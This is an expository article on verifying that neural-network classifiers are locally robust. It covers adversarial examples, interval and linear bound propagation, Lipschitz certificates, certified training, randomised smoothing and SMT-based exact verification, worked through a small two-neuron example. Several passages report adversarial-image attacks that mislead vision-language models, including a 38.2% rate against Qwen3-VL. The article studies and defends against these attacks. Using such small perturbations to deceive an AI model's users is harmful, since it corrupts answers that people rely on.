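# Certifying That a Neural-Network Classifier's Answer Stays Constant: Verification, Stable Regions and Computability

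## What a claim of local robustness says

A neural-network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the program's many numerical weights until its answers match most of a set of labelled examples. Neural-network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of a trained classifier for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. Much of this work concerns local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input close enough to that one. The subject also draws on computable analysis, the theory of computation on real numbers, to establish what kinds of questions about a classifier a program could answer.

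Interest in local robustness grew out of the discovery that image classifiers with excellent test results misclassified images that differed from correctly classified ones by changes too small for the human eye to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit this discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others. In their own demonstration, they shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon. An adversarial example is an input like this one, which is close to a given input and should receive the same class but doesn't. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that the weakness persists by misleading GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok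 4.2 with slightly altered images, using only techniques that are about a decade old.

### Scores, margins and a small example

In the simplest networks, called feedforward networks, numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero. This operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and each place in the network that performs it is called a neuron. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score.

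The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If we vary the input but keep computing the margin for the originally predicted class, the classifier's answer changes where the margin falls below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score.

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons and two classes is enough to show all of this:

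h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

m = h1 − h2 + 1.5

One can read h1 + 1.5 as the score of class A and h2 as the score of class B, so m is the margin of A over B. The class is A if m is positive and B if m is negative. At the point (1, 0), both neurons output 1, so the margin is 1.5 and the class is A.

### Balls, stable regions and the robust radius

To say that two inputs are close enough, we need a way to measure distance. The l2 norm is straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Verification papers often use it because it suits images. For example, a limit of 4/255 lets every pixel value move by up to four of its 255 steps, or 1.6% of the full range. Such a change is visually small but enough for an attack. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) chose pairs of images and altered the first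 by at most this much. In 38.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, then named the second image's object as the main one and answered that this object was present and the original was not.

A ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. In the l2 norm it is round. In the l-infinity norm it is a square in two dimensions, a cube in three, and a box with thousands of sides for an image. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 4/255 moves the image by about 0.016 in the l-infinity norm and 0.87 in the l2 norm.

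Write c(x) for the class of x. The classifier is locally robust at x with radius r if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, c(x′) = c(x).

A stable region is a set of inputs, of any shape, that the classifier assigns to the same class. Local robustness means that a particular ball is a stable region. The robust radius at x is the largest radius below which every ball around x is stable. It depends on the input and the norm. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning unless it specifies the input, the norm and the radius.

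For the example network, we can find the robust radius at (1, 0) by hand. At any point in the l-infinity ball of radius r, x1 lies within r of 1 and x2 within r of 0. The sum inside h2 exceeds the sum inside h1 by (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2, which is at most 2r. Replacing negative numbers by zero never widens the gap between two numbers, so h2 also exceeds h1 by at most 2r, and the margin m is at least 1.5 − 2r everywhere in the ball. The margin equals this bound at the corner (1 + r, −r), where h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 + 2r. The lowest margin in the ball is therefore 1.5 − 2r, which is zero when r = 0.75, so the robust radius is 0.75.

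At exactly r = 0.75, the ball touches the decision boundary, and published definitions differ on whether such a tie is allowed. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) requires the winning score to be strictly higher than every other, so a tie is a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that the score differences be at least zero, so the ball of radius 0.75 passes. The difference rarely matters in practice, but most of the trouble with computability arises at ties.

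At (1, 0) the l2 robust radius is also 0.75, because the nearest boundary point lies straight below. At the origin, where the margin is again 1.5, the two radii differ. The nearest boundary point is (0.75, −0.75), which is 0.75 away in the l-infinity norm but about 1.06 away in the l2 norm.

A claim of local robustness concerns one input at a time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that people commonly judge a whole network by its robustness around a chosen set of inputs, but that this guarantees nothing for balls around other inputs.

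### Stable neurons and correct answers

Verification papers also use the term "stable neuron", which is distinct from a stable region. A neuron is stable over a region if, for every input in the region, its ReLU stays on (the sum entering it is never negative) or stays off (the sum is never positive). On that region the neuron computes a linear function or outputs zero, which makes the network easier to bound.

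Neither kind of stability implies the other. In the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), both sums in the example network stay at or above zero, so both neurons are stable. At radius 0.7, each neuron switches off somewhere in the ball, but the margin never drops below 0.1 and the class is A throughout. In the ball of radius 0.5 around (3, −0.75), both neurons stay on, but the class changes from A to B as x2 falls below −0.75.

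Stability also doesn't imply correctness. The formal definition compares the classifier's answers only with each other, not with the correct class. If the right class at (1, 0) were B, the network would be wrong on the entire ball of radius 0.7, and the proof that the ball is stable would still be valid. A program that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite robust radius at every input. Many evaluations therefore count only inputs that the network classifies correctly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, argues that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness.

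Even when the answer at the centre is correct, the ball might contain inputs that deserve another class. To rule this out, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), an early paper in the field, explicitly assumes that the user specifies a region in which a human observer would give every input the same class. No verifier checks that assumption. It is hard to dispute for a change of one step per pixel, but it becomes less plausible as the radius grows.

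### What a verifier may answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network over a whole region of inputs. For local robustness, it either proves that the region is stable, finds a counterexample (an input in the region with a different class), or stops without an answer. If it proves that the region is stable, the proved statement is called a certificate.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues use a looser notion of completeness, which requires only that the verifier return "true" whenever the property is true. They observe that a search for adversarial examples is complete in this sense if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. When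 no adversarial example exists, the search finds none and correctly returns "true". It is not sound, though, because it also returns "true" when it misses an example that exists.

Soundness and completeness describe a particular program, but we can also ask whether any program could solve the problem. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, and semi-decidable if some algorithm halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever otherwise. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) applies these notions to real-valued inputs, which an algorithm receives only as a sequence of better and better approximations.

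The example network shows what difference this makes. Suppose a program must find out whether the margin is positive at some input, and can ask for x1 and x2 to as many digits as it likes. If the margin is positive, then at some point the digits rule out every other possibility and the program can halt with a yes. If the margin is exactly zero, no finite number of digits will ever exclude a tiny positive value, and the program keeps asking. The question is semi-decidable, and over all real inputs it is not decidable. (Computable analysis treats the endless run as an outcome in its own right, "no answer".)

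### Sampling and proof

An alternative to a proof is to test many inputs from the ball and see whether the class changes. A single change disproves robustness, but a sample with no changes can miss a region of another class, even in two dimensions. In the l-infinity ball of radius 0.76 around (1, 0), just beyond the robust radius, class B takes up 0.44% of the area. A hundred points drawn uniformly at random have about a 64% chance of all landing in class A.

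For images the odds are far worse. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input with n coordinates at l2 distance d from a flat decision boundary. They draw random points from an l2 ball of radius R around the input, where R is at least d, and prove that the chance of landing on the far side is at most

½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

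The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates, n. If the noise can reach twice as far as the smallest adversarial change (R = 2d), the bound is 0.375 for two coordinates and below 1 in 10^192 for the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image.

The reason is that small changes can add up. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. An attacker who can change each input by ε moves each one in the direction that raises the score, so all n effects add up. Random changes raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, the attacker's total effect grows in proportion to n, while the typical random effect grows only in proportion to the square root of n. For 3,072 inputs, the attacker's effect is about 55 times larger.

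Sutton and colleagues also measured the effect on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, into two-class problems and trained a network on each. The typical network classified 95.8% of its test images correctly. A gradient-based attack, which follows the slope of the network's error to find a harmful direction, succeeded on about 90% of them. For each successfully attacked image, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to twice the size of the attack. These changed the network's answer for 0.17% of the images. At five times the size the figure was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%.

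Those rates are small, but they are well above what the formula for a flat boundary allows. Either the boundaries of real networks curve around the images, or the attack did not always find the nearest boundary point. The formula's exponent may therefore not hold exactly for trained networks. The practical lesson still holds, because all 2,000 samples usually agreed even for images that were easy to attack.

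The same gap appears in other networks. Zhang and colleagues report in *PRBench* that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.85% accuracy kept its correct answers 97.64% of the time under uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but its accuracy under strong attacks was 0.0%. They consider the noise result more relevant for many applications. That seems right where random sensor noise is the only threat, because sampling then estimates the probability that matters. But it doesn't estimate local robustness, which fails if even one nearby input gets a different answer.

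Accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Their mean accuracy was 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. A verifier tested 100 images per network at an l-infinity radius of 0.007 and certified 54.3% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Part of that spread may come from the verifier, which had five minutes per image and may have failed to certify some stable images.

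A gradient-based attack is a much better test than random noise because it searches for the lowest margin. Anderson and colleagues still class it as unsound, because it can stop at a point where the margin is low but positive and miss a lower one elsewhere in the region. For the example network, the inequality m ≥ 1.5 − 2r bounded the margin over the whole ball, with no need to test individual points. A verifier has to find an inequality of that kind for a network with thousands or millions of neurons.

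## Proving stability by bounding the network's outputs

Most verifiers look for such an inequality by computing a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region. The set may also contain outputs the network can't produce there. To certify local robustness, the verifier needs only a lower bound on the margin over that set. If the bound is positive, the margin is positive at every input in the ball, so the predicted class is the same throughout. With more than two classes, the verifier needs a positive lower bound on the score difference between the predicted class and each of the others.

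Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that a lower bound below zero is inconclusive, because the margin may really drop below zero somewhere or the computed set may contain outputs that no input produces. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call a robust input that a verifier fails to certify a false negative. A sound verifier has no false positives, so one success proves an input robust even if every other verifier fails. They therefore saved time by running a faster verifier first and a slower one only on the inputs that remained. On a network for handwritten digits, at most 48% of the inputs could have been robust. The slower verifier alone certified 22% in 156 minutes, and the two together certified 36% in 72 minutes. The pair did better because the slower verifier often failed to converge, sometimes on inputs that the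 faster one could certify.

The main methods differ in the shape of the enclosing set, and therefore in how much of the relation between neurons they keep.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest enclosure gives every number in the network its own lower and upper bound and pushes these bounds through the layers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a midpoint and a half-width. If the numbers entering a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths ρ, and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, then the results have

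midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|ρ,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example network, take the l-infinity ball of radius r around (1, 0). The input x1 lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, and x2 between −r and r, so both sums lie between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r. Up to r = 0.5 neither sum can be negative, and h1 and h2 have the same bounds as the sums. The lowest margin these intervals permit combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2:

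(1 − 2r) − (1 + 2r) + 1.5 = 1.5 − 4r.

This is positive only for radii below 0.375, half the robust radius of 0.75. It combines h1 = 1 − 2r with h2 = 1 + 2r, but these values can't occur together, because the first requires x1 = 1 − r and the second requires x1 = 1 + r. The neurons' intervals don't record that both depend on the same x1.

Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, calls this the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. The simplest example is x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a result between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. A closely related problem, the wrapping effect, occurs when a layer rotates its inputs. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If each layer turns the previous box by 45 degrees, then after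 eight layers the original square is back in its starting position, but the box is 16 times as wide. The first layer of the example network turns its inputs once in this way and also stretches them. The pair of sums (1 − 2r, 1 + 2r), which spoiled the bound above, is a corner of the box that lies outside the rotated square.

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss at the last layer by subtracting one class's score formula from the other's before inserting any intervals. Suppose two classes have the scores h + 1 and h, with h between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1. If the formulas are subtracted first, h cancels and the margin is exactly 1. The formula for m in the example network already includes this subtraction.

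### Linear bounds and the triangle

The same cancellation can help in the earlier layers if the verifier bounds each neuron by linear functions of other neurons instead of by constants. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN. It is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023).

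The method starts with bounds l and u on the sum z that enters each neuron. A stable neuron, with l at least zero or u at most zero, is already linear and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1.

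The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball. On an l-infinity ball of radius r around x⁰, the lowest value of this function is a·x⁰ + b minus r times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a. The verifier computes the bounds l and u by applying the same procedure to one neuron at a time.

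For the example network with r up to 0.5, both neurons stay on. Substitution gives (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 1.5 = 2·x2 + 1.5. The x1 terms cancel, so the exact lowest value is 1.5 − 2r.

Above r = 0.5 both neurons are unstable, with l = 1 − 2r and u = 1 + 2r. The upper line has slope s = (1 + 2r)/(4r), and substitution gives

m ≥ α(x1 + x2) − s(x1 − x2 + 2r − 1) + 1.5.

How far this reaches depends on the lower slope α.

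| Lower slope α for h1 | Lower bound on the margin for r above 0.5 | Radii certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 − 2r | up to 0.5, where both neurons are still stable |
| 1 | 2 − 3r | below 2/3 |
| s, parallel to the upper line | 1 + 1/(4r) − 2r | below (1 + √3)/4, about 0.683 |

Zhang and colleagues set the slope to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here the rule gives 1, but the parallel slope gives a slightly tighter bound because it makes x1 cancel again. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used the parallel slope, yet Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did on two large networks. So the better choice depends on the network and the input, and Durand notes that no theoretical result identifies the best slope in advance. Xu and colleagues' method, α-CROWN, searches for better slopes by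 adjusting them all along the gradient of the bound. Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, the search can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

A verifier can also keep both extreme lower lines at once, requiring h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Finding the lowest margin under these constraints is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. Xu and colleagues explain that, for fixed l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. A verifier using the triangle therefore can't certify more than 0.683 at (1, 0) either. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program, because it also tunes the slopes that determine l and u in the intermediate layers, whereas the linear program takes those bounds as given.

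The remaining gap between 0.683 and 0.75 again comes from ignoring dependence. The triangle encloses each neuron separately, so it admits pairs of values that the two neurons never take together. At r = 0.7, the relaxed problem has its lowest margin, about −0.04, at the input (0.7, −0.7), where h1 is 0 and the upper line lets h2 reach 1.54. In the real network, h1 = 0 implies that x1 is at most −x2, so h2 is at most −2·x2. This never exceeds 1.4 in this ball, and the true margin never falls below 0.1.

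Zonotopes offer another way to track shared inputs. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, x1 = 1 + r·ε1 and x2 = r·ε2. While both neurons stay on, ε1 cancels and the margin is 1.5 + 2r·ε2. An unstable neuron's output is confined to a band between two parallel lines, and a new symbol represents its position inside the band. As Durand explains, the method yields the same set as the parallel linear bounds without backward substitution, but it adds a symbol for every unstable neuron. At (1, 0), where the parallel slope is the best one, zonotopes also certify radii below 0.683.

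Both families are in use today. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which builds on linear bounds, won the contest. PyRAT and CORA, which rely on zonotopes, came third and fourth of seven. All three also split the problem into cases.

Linear bounds also work for activation functions other than the ReLU, but someone has to derive good lines for each one. A tool can instead break a complicated function into simple operations and bound those in turn, but this loses more of the dependence between quantities. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, discuss swish, which multiplies x by a smooth step function of x. A tool that bounds the step first and then the product partly loses the information that both factors come from the same x. Their method automatically finds lines for the whole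 function, then checks them with a solver. The final output bounds were often two to five times tighter.

### Lipschitz certificates

A different approach is to bound how fast the margin can change. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a constant L times the change in its input. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, call the property a key tool for certifying robustness, and extend it from raw data to properties of the data, such as how many Boolean operators (like OR) an input string contains. If the margin m has the constant L in the chosen norm, then at distance r from x it is still at least m(x) − Lr. The robust radius is therefore at least

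m(x) / L.

With several classes, the verifier divides each score difference by its own constant and takes the smallest result. The hard part is finding a good value for L. Once L is known, certifying an input takes no more computation than running the network on it.

The easiest way to bound the change in the margin is to multiply the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. The ReLU never stretches a change, so its factor is 1. In the l-infinity norm, changing both inputs by r can change a sum in the first layer of the example by as much as 2r, so that layer's factor is 2. The last layer subtracts h2 from h1, so changing each by t can change the margin by as much as 2t, and its factor is also 2. The product is 4, so the certified radius at (1, 0) is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

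That is the same radius as interval bounds gave, for much the same reason. The margin can reach the product of 4 only if h1 falls by 2r while h2 rises by 2r. If x1 changes by d1 and x2 by d2, the two sums change by d1 + d2 and d1 − d2. The first can fall by 2r only if both inputs fall by r, and then the second doesn't change. The true Lipschitz constant of the margin is 2, so the exact robust radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

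Even the true Lipschitz constant can certify too small a radius, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere. In the l2 norm the true constant is also 2, so the certificate at the origin is again 0.75, but the robust radius there is about 1.06. Between the origin and the nearest boundary point only h2 is active, so the margin falls at a rate of √2 rather than 2. In large ReLU networks this looseness accumulates across layers. Zhang and colleagues warn that bounds from weight norms can be very loose because they ignore the special form of the ReLU. One remedy is to design the network to be easy to certify. Durand mentions SortNet, whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction.

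### The limit of bounding one neuron at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether more computing power could remove the looseness that comes from the relaxation. They put the existing verifiers based on linear programs into a single framework and solved the best relaxation in that framework exactly, which for ReLU networks means using the triangle for every unstable neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, on networks trained normally and robustly to recognise digits and small photographs. The exact solutions barely narrowed the gap between the radii that verifiers could certify and those at which attacks succeeded. Weak attacks could account for part of that gap, but the result shows that better solvers for the same relaxation won't close it.

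The problem appears in very small functions too. The larger of two numbers, max(x, y), equals y + max(0, x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the larger one is at most 1, but the triangle's upper line bounds max(0, x − y) by (x − y + 1)/2, so the relaxed output can reach 1.5 at x = y = 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in such a way that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. This is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact range. For functions of a single input, intervals can be exact for any piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, provided one picks the right network. The triangle can also be exact for convex ones such as |x|, for which no network makes intervals exact.

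To get past the barrier, a verifier must keep relations that the triangle relaxation discards. Multi-neuron relaxations do this by enclosing several neurons of a layer jointly. In the example, the enclosure can be the smallest convex set containing every combination of x1, x2, h1 and h2 that occurs in the ball. The margin is linear in these quantities, so its minimum over that set equals its true minimum, and the certificate reaches 0.75. Computing such sets for many neurons at once takes a lot of computation, so in practice the groups stay small.

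*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) improves the bound on a single neuron instead. The triangle bounds h2 as a function of the single number x1 − x2, whereas the tighter relaxation bounds it as a function of x1 and x2 separately. This also makes the bound in the example exact. Along the edge of the square where x2 = −r, the neuron h2 is always on and equals x1 + r. The tightest upper bound over the whole square equals h2 on that edge, where the margin is lowest. In experiments, the stronger of the paper's two methods took about 1.2 to 2.7 times as long to generate bounds as a plain linear program.

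Semidefinite programs add quadratic constraints on the neurons and usually give even tighter bounds, but they scale poorly to deep networks. Maleki and colleagues describe a recent hybrid, SDP-CROWN, which adds some of those constraints to linear bound propagation and still scales to deep networks.

### Training a network to suit the bound

Developers can also change the network so that a bound that is quick to compute works, instead of improving the bound. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct labels. Adversarial training replaces each training input with an adversarial example found by an attack, and so reduces a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. A network trained this way may resist the attack but still have counterexamples. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an "eight" for which an attack with 200 steps and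 ten restarts found no misclassification, but an exhaustive search found a nearby image that the network classified as a "two".

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the version by Gowal and colleagues, interval propagation supplies bounds on all the scores. The program then forms an imaginary set of scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound, and computes the loss of that set. No input in the ball can have a higher loss. The full training objective is

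κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss of the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and radius zero, which is ordinary training. The radius then grows slowly to its target while κ falls, typically to one half. Training is unstable without this gradual schedule. As the schedule proceeds, the weights adapt until the interval bounds become fairly tight, though the same bounds are loose for an ordinary network.

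Training a network for certification lowers its ordinary accuracy. In 2018, the method of Gowal and colleagues set a record for certified networks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity radius of 8/255. According to *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019), that network classified only 49.49% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with over 95% for the best ordinary networks. This may be because the half-widths in the propagation formula grow with |W| at every layer, so training favours weights that keep them small, which restricts the functions the network can represent.

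Training with interval bounds has usually worked better than training with tighter bounds, although one would expect tighter bounds to restrict the network less and so produce better networks. Durand credits the explanation to Jovanović and others, who argue that a training bound should change continuously with the weights and shouldn't be too sensitive to them. Intervals meet both conditions, and the linear methods fail at least one. For example, the slope rule of Zhang and colleagues breaks continuity because the lower slope jumps from 0 to 1 when u overtakes |l|. A bound that is tight for a finished network can therefore still be a poor guide for adjusting its weights.

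Recent methods combine the two kinds of training. SABR propagates intervals from a small box around an adversarial example instead of from the full ball. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. This mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so it doesn't itself yield a certificate, but a verifier can look for one after training. Durand compiles results for CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, ordinary accuracy rises from 68.06% with pure interval training to 80.11% with MTL-IBP, and the share of certified images also rises. At 8/255, most of the loss in ordinary accuracy remains, since MTL-IBP raises it only from 48.94% to 53.35% and SortNet does slightly better at 54.84%.

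These networks also need a better verifier than the one used in training. Intervals certify fewer than 1% of the test images for networks trained with such mixed losses on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, while linear bounds with intermediate values computed from intervals certify about 23%. A low certified share may therefore result from a mismatch between the training bound and the verifier, rather than from instability in the network.

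### Whether an easily certified network can also be accurate

The loss of accuracy raises the question of whether accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist at all. The way a network computes a function matters here as much as the function itself. Consider the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. One network could compute it as

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1),

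and another as

max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic bounds the first formula's output between −1 and 2. It bounds the second formula's output between 0 and 1, which is the exact range because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values.

In 2019 Baader and colleagues proved that any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs can be approximated by a ReLU network that interval propagation bounds tightly. For any δ > 0, there is a network for which interval propagation gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set. A single point counts as a box, so the network also approximates f itself to within δ. So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that computes nearly the same function, and interval propagation can certify it nearly as well as a complete verifier could certify the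 original. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a corresponding result for floating-point arithmetic.

The proof builds the network explicitly. It cuts f into thin horizontal slices and approximates each slice by a sum of local bumps placed on a grid. A ReLU caps each sum, so the interval for a slice is no wider than the slice's height. The grid is fine enough that only four slices can contribute error, two for the lower bound and two for the upper. The total error therefore stays below δ however large the box is.

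This construction is impractical for image classifiers, because a grid with only two points per coordinate already has 2^3072 points for a small colour image with 3072 coordinates. The theorem doesn't limit the network's size or provide a training method. Baader and colleagues conclude that if a search fails to find an accurate, certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

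Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to conflict with the preceding one. Their example has three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer can classify them so that every ball of radius below 1 around each point is stable, but no ReLU network of any shape lets interval propagation prove all of those balls stable. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If the classes alternate along a longer row of points with the same spacing, interval propagation cannot prove any such network stable at radius α around every point once the row has 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up, which is nine points at α = 0.5.

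The two theorems are compatible because they require different degrees of precision. In the three-point problem, the class must change exactly at −1 and 1, where the margin shrinks to zero, so any error δ > 0 makes the proof fail for balls that come close enough to those points. For a fixed radius such as 0.99, one can choose a continuous f that equals 1 or −1 throughout the three balls and changes sign in the narrow gaps between them. Stability can then be proved for a network with δ = 0.5. The result on max(x, y) also concerns exact bounds, so it doesn't conflict with the approximation theorem either.

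Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point result does not support so strong a claim, because evaluations use a fixed radius. When that radius leaves some room between the classes, there are accurate networks that intervals can certify. It is still unknown how large these networks must be and whether training can find them.

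### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network by certifying a different classifier. Baader and colleagues contrast this statistical approach, which they credit to Cohen and others (2019), with the methods that bound a network's outputs. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. If that class has probability p, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the l2 distance

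σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The formula comes from the worst possible case. Moving the input by a distance d lowers p the most if the inputs of the winning class fill everything on one side of a flat boundary and the move heads straight for that boundary. Even then the probability stays above one half until d reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program draws many noisy copies and uses a lower estimate of p that holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate therefore carries a small chance of error. It also applies only to the noise-averaged classifier, and the original network may still change its answer well inside the certified radius.

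## Exact verification, its cost and its decidability

Bounding each neuron separately leaves the example network undecided at radius 0.7. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of about −0.043 on the margin, but the true minimum is 0.1. An exact verifier finds the true minimum by treating each ReLU's two modes, on and off, separately. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the exact lowest margin over the inputs that produce those modes. Checking every combination of modes decides any question of local robustness in the l-infinity norm, but a region with n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n combinations.

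### Satisfiability with linear arithmetic

One approach is to write down the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet and ask a solver whether any numbers satisfy them all. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, define verification queries in this way, as statements that a certain kind of input exists. If the conditions have no solution, the region is stable. For the example at radius 0.7 they are:

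0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.7 and −0.7 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7

either x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h1 = x1 + x2, or x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0

either x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and h2 = x1 − x2, or x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0

h1 − h2 + 1.5 ≤ 0

The last line treats a tie as a counterexample. Replacing "≤" by "<" there would allow ties.

Choosing one side of each "either" gives four sets of linear inequalities. If both neurons are on, the last line becomes 2·x2 + 1.5 ≤ 0, so x2 must be at most −0.75, which is outside the ball. If only h2 is on, the last line requires h2 ≥ 1.5, but h2 never exceeds 1.4 in this ball when h1 is off. If h2 is off, the last line requires h1 ≤ −1.5, which is impossible whether h1 is on or off. None of the four sets has a solution, so the ball is stable.

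The last argument ruled out two combinations at once, because it never used the mode of h1. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) use the same kind of shortcut. One part of an SMT solver makes the either-or choices, and another checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. When they don't, the solver identifies which choices caused the conflict and records that those choices can't occur together. Here it would record that h2 must be on, and would not try the two combinations with h2 off separately. Kaulen and colleagues describe a current tool, NeuralSAT, that combines this conflict learning with bounds on the network's neurons.

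Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) is designed to avoid choosing between a neuron's two modes. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and keeps a tentative value for every quantity in the network. At first it ignores the ReLUs and adjusts the values until they satisfy the linear conditions. A neuron might then have a sum of 1.4 but an output of 1.54. Reluplex changes one of the two numbers to match the other, then repairs any linear conditions this breaks. It splits a neuron into its two modes only if repairs to that neuron keep failing.

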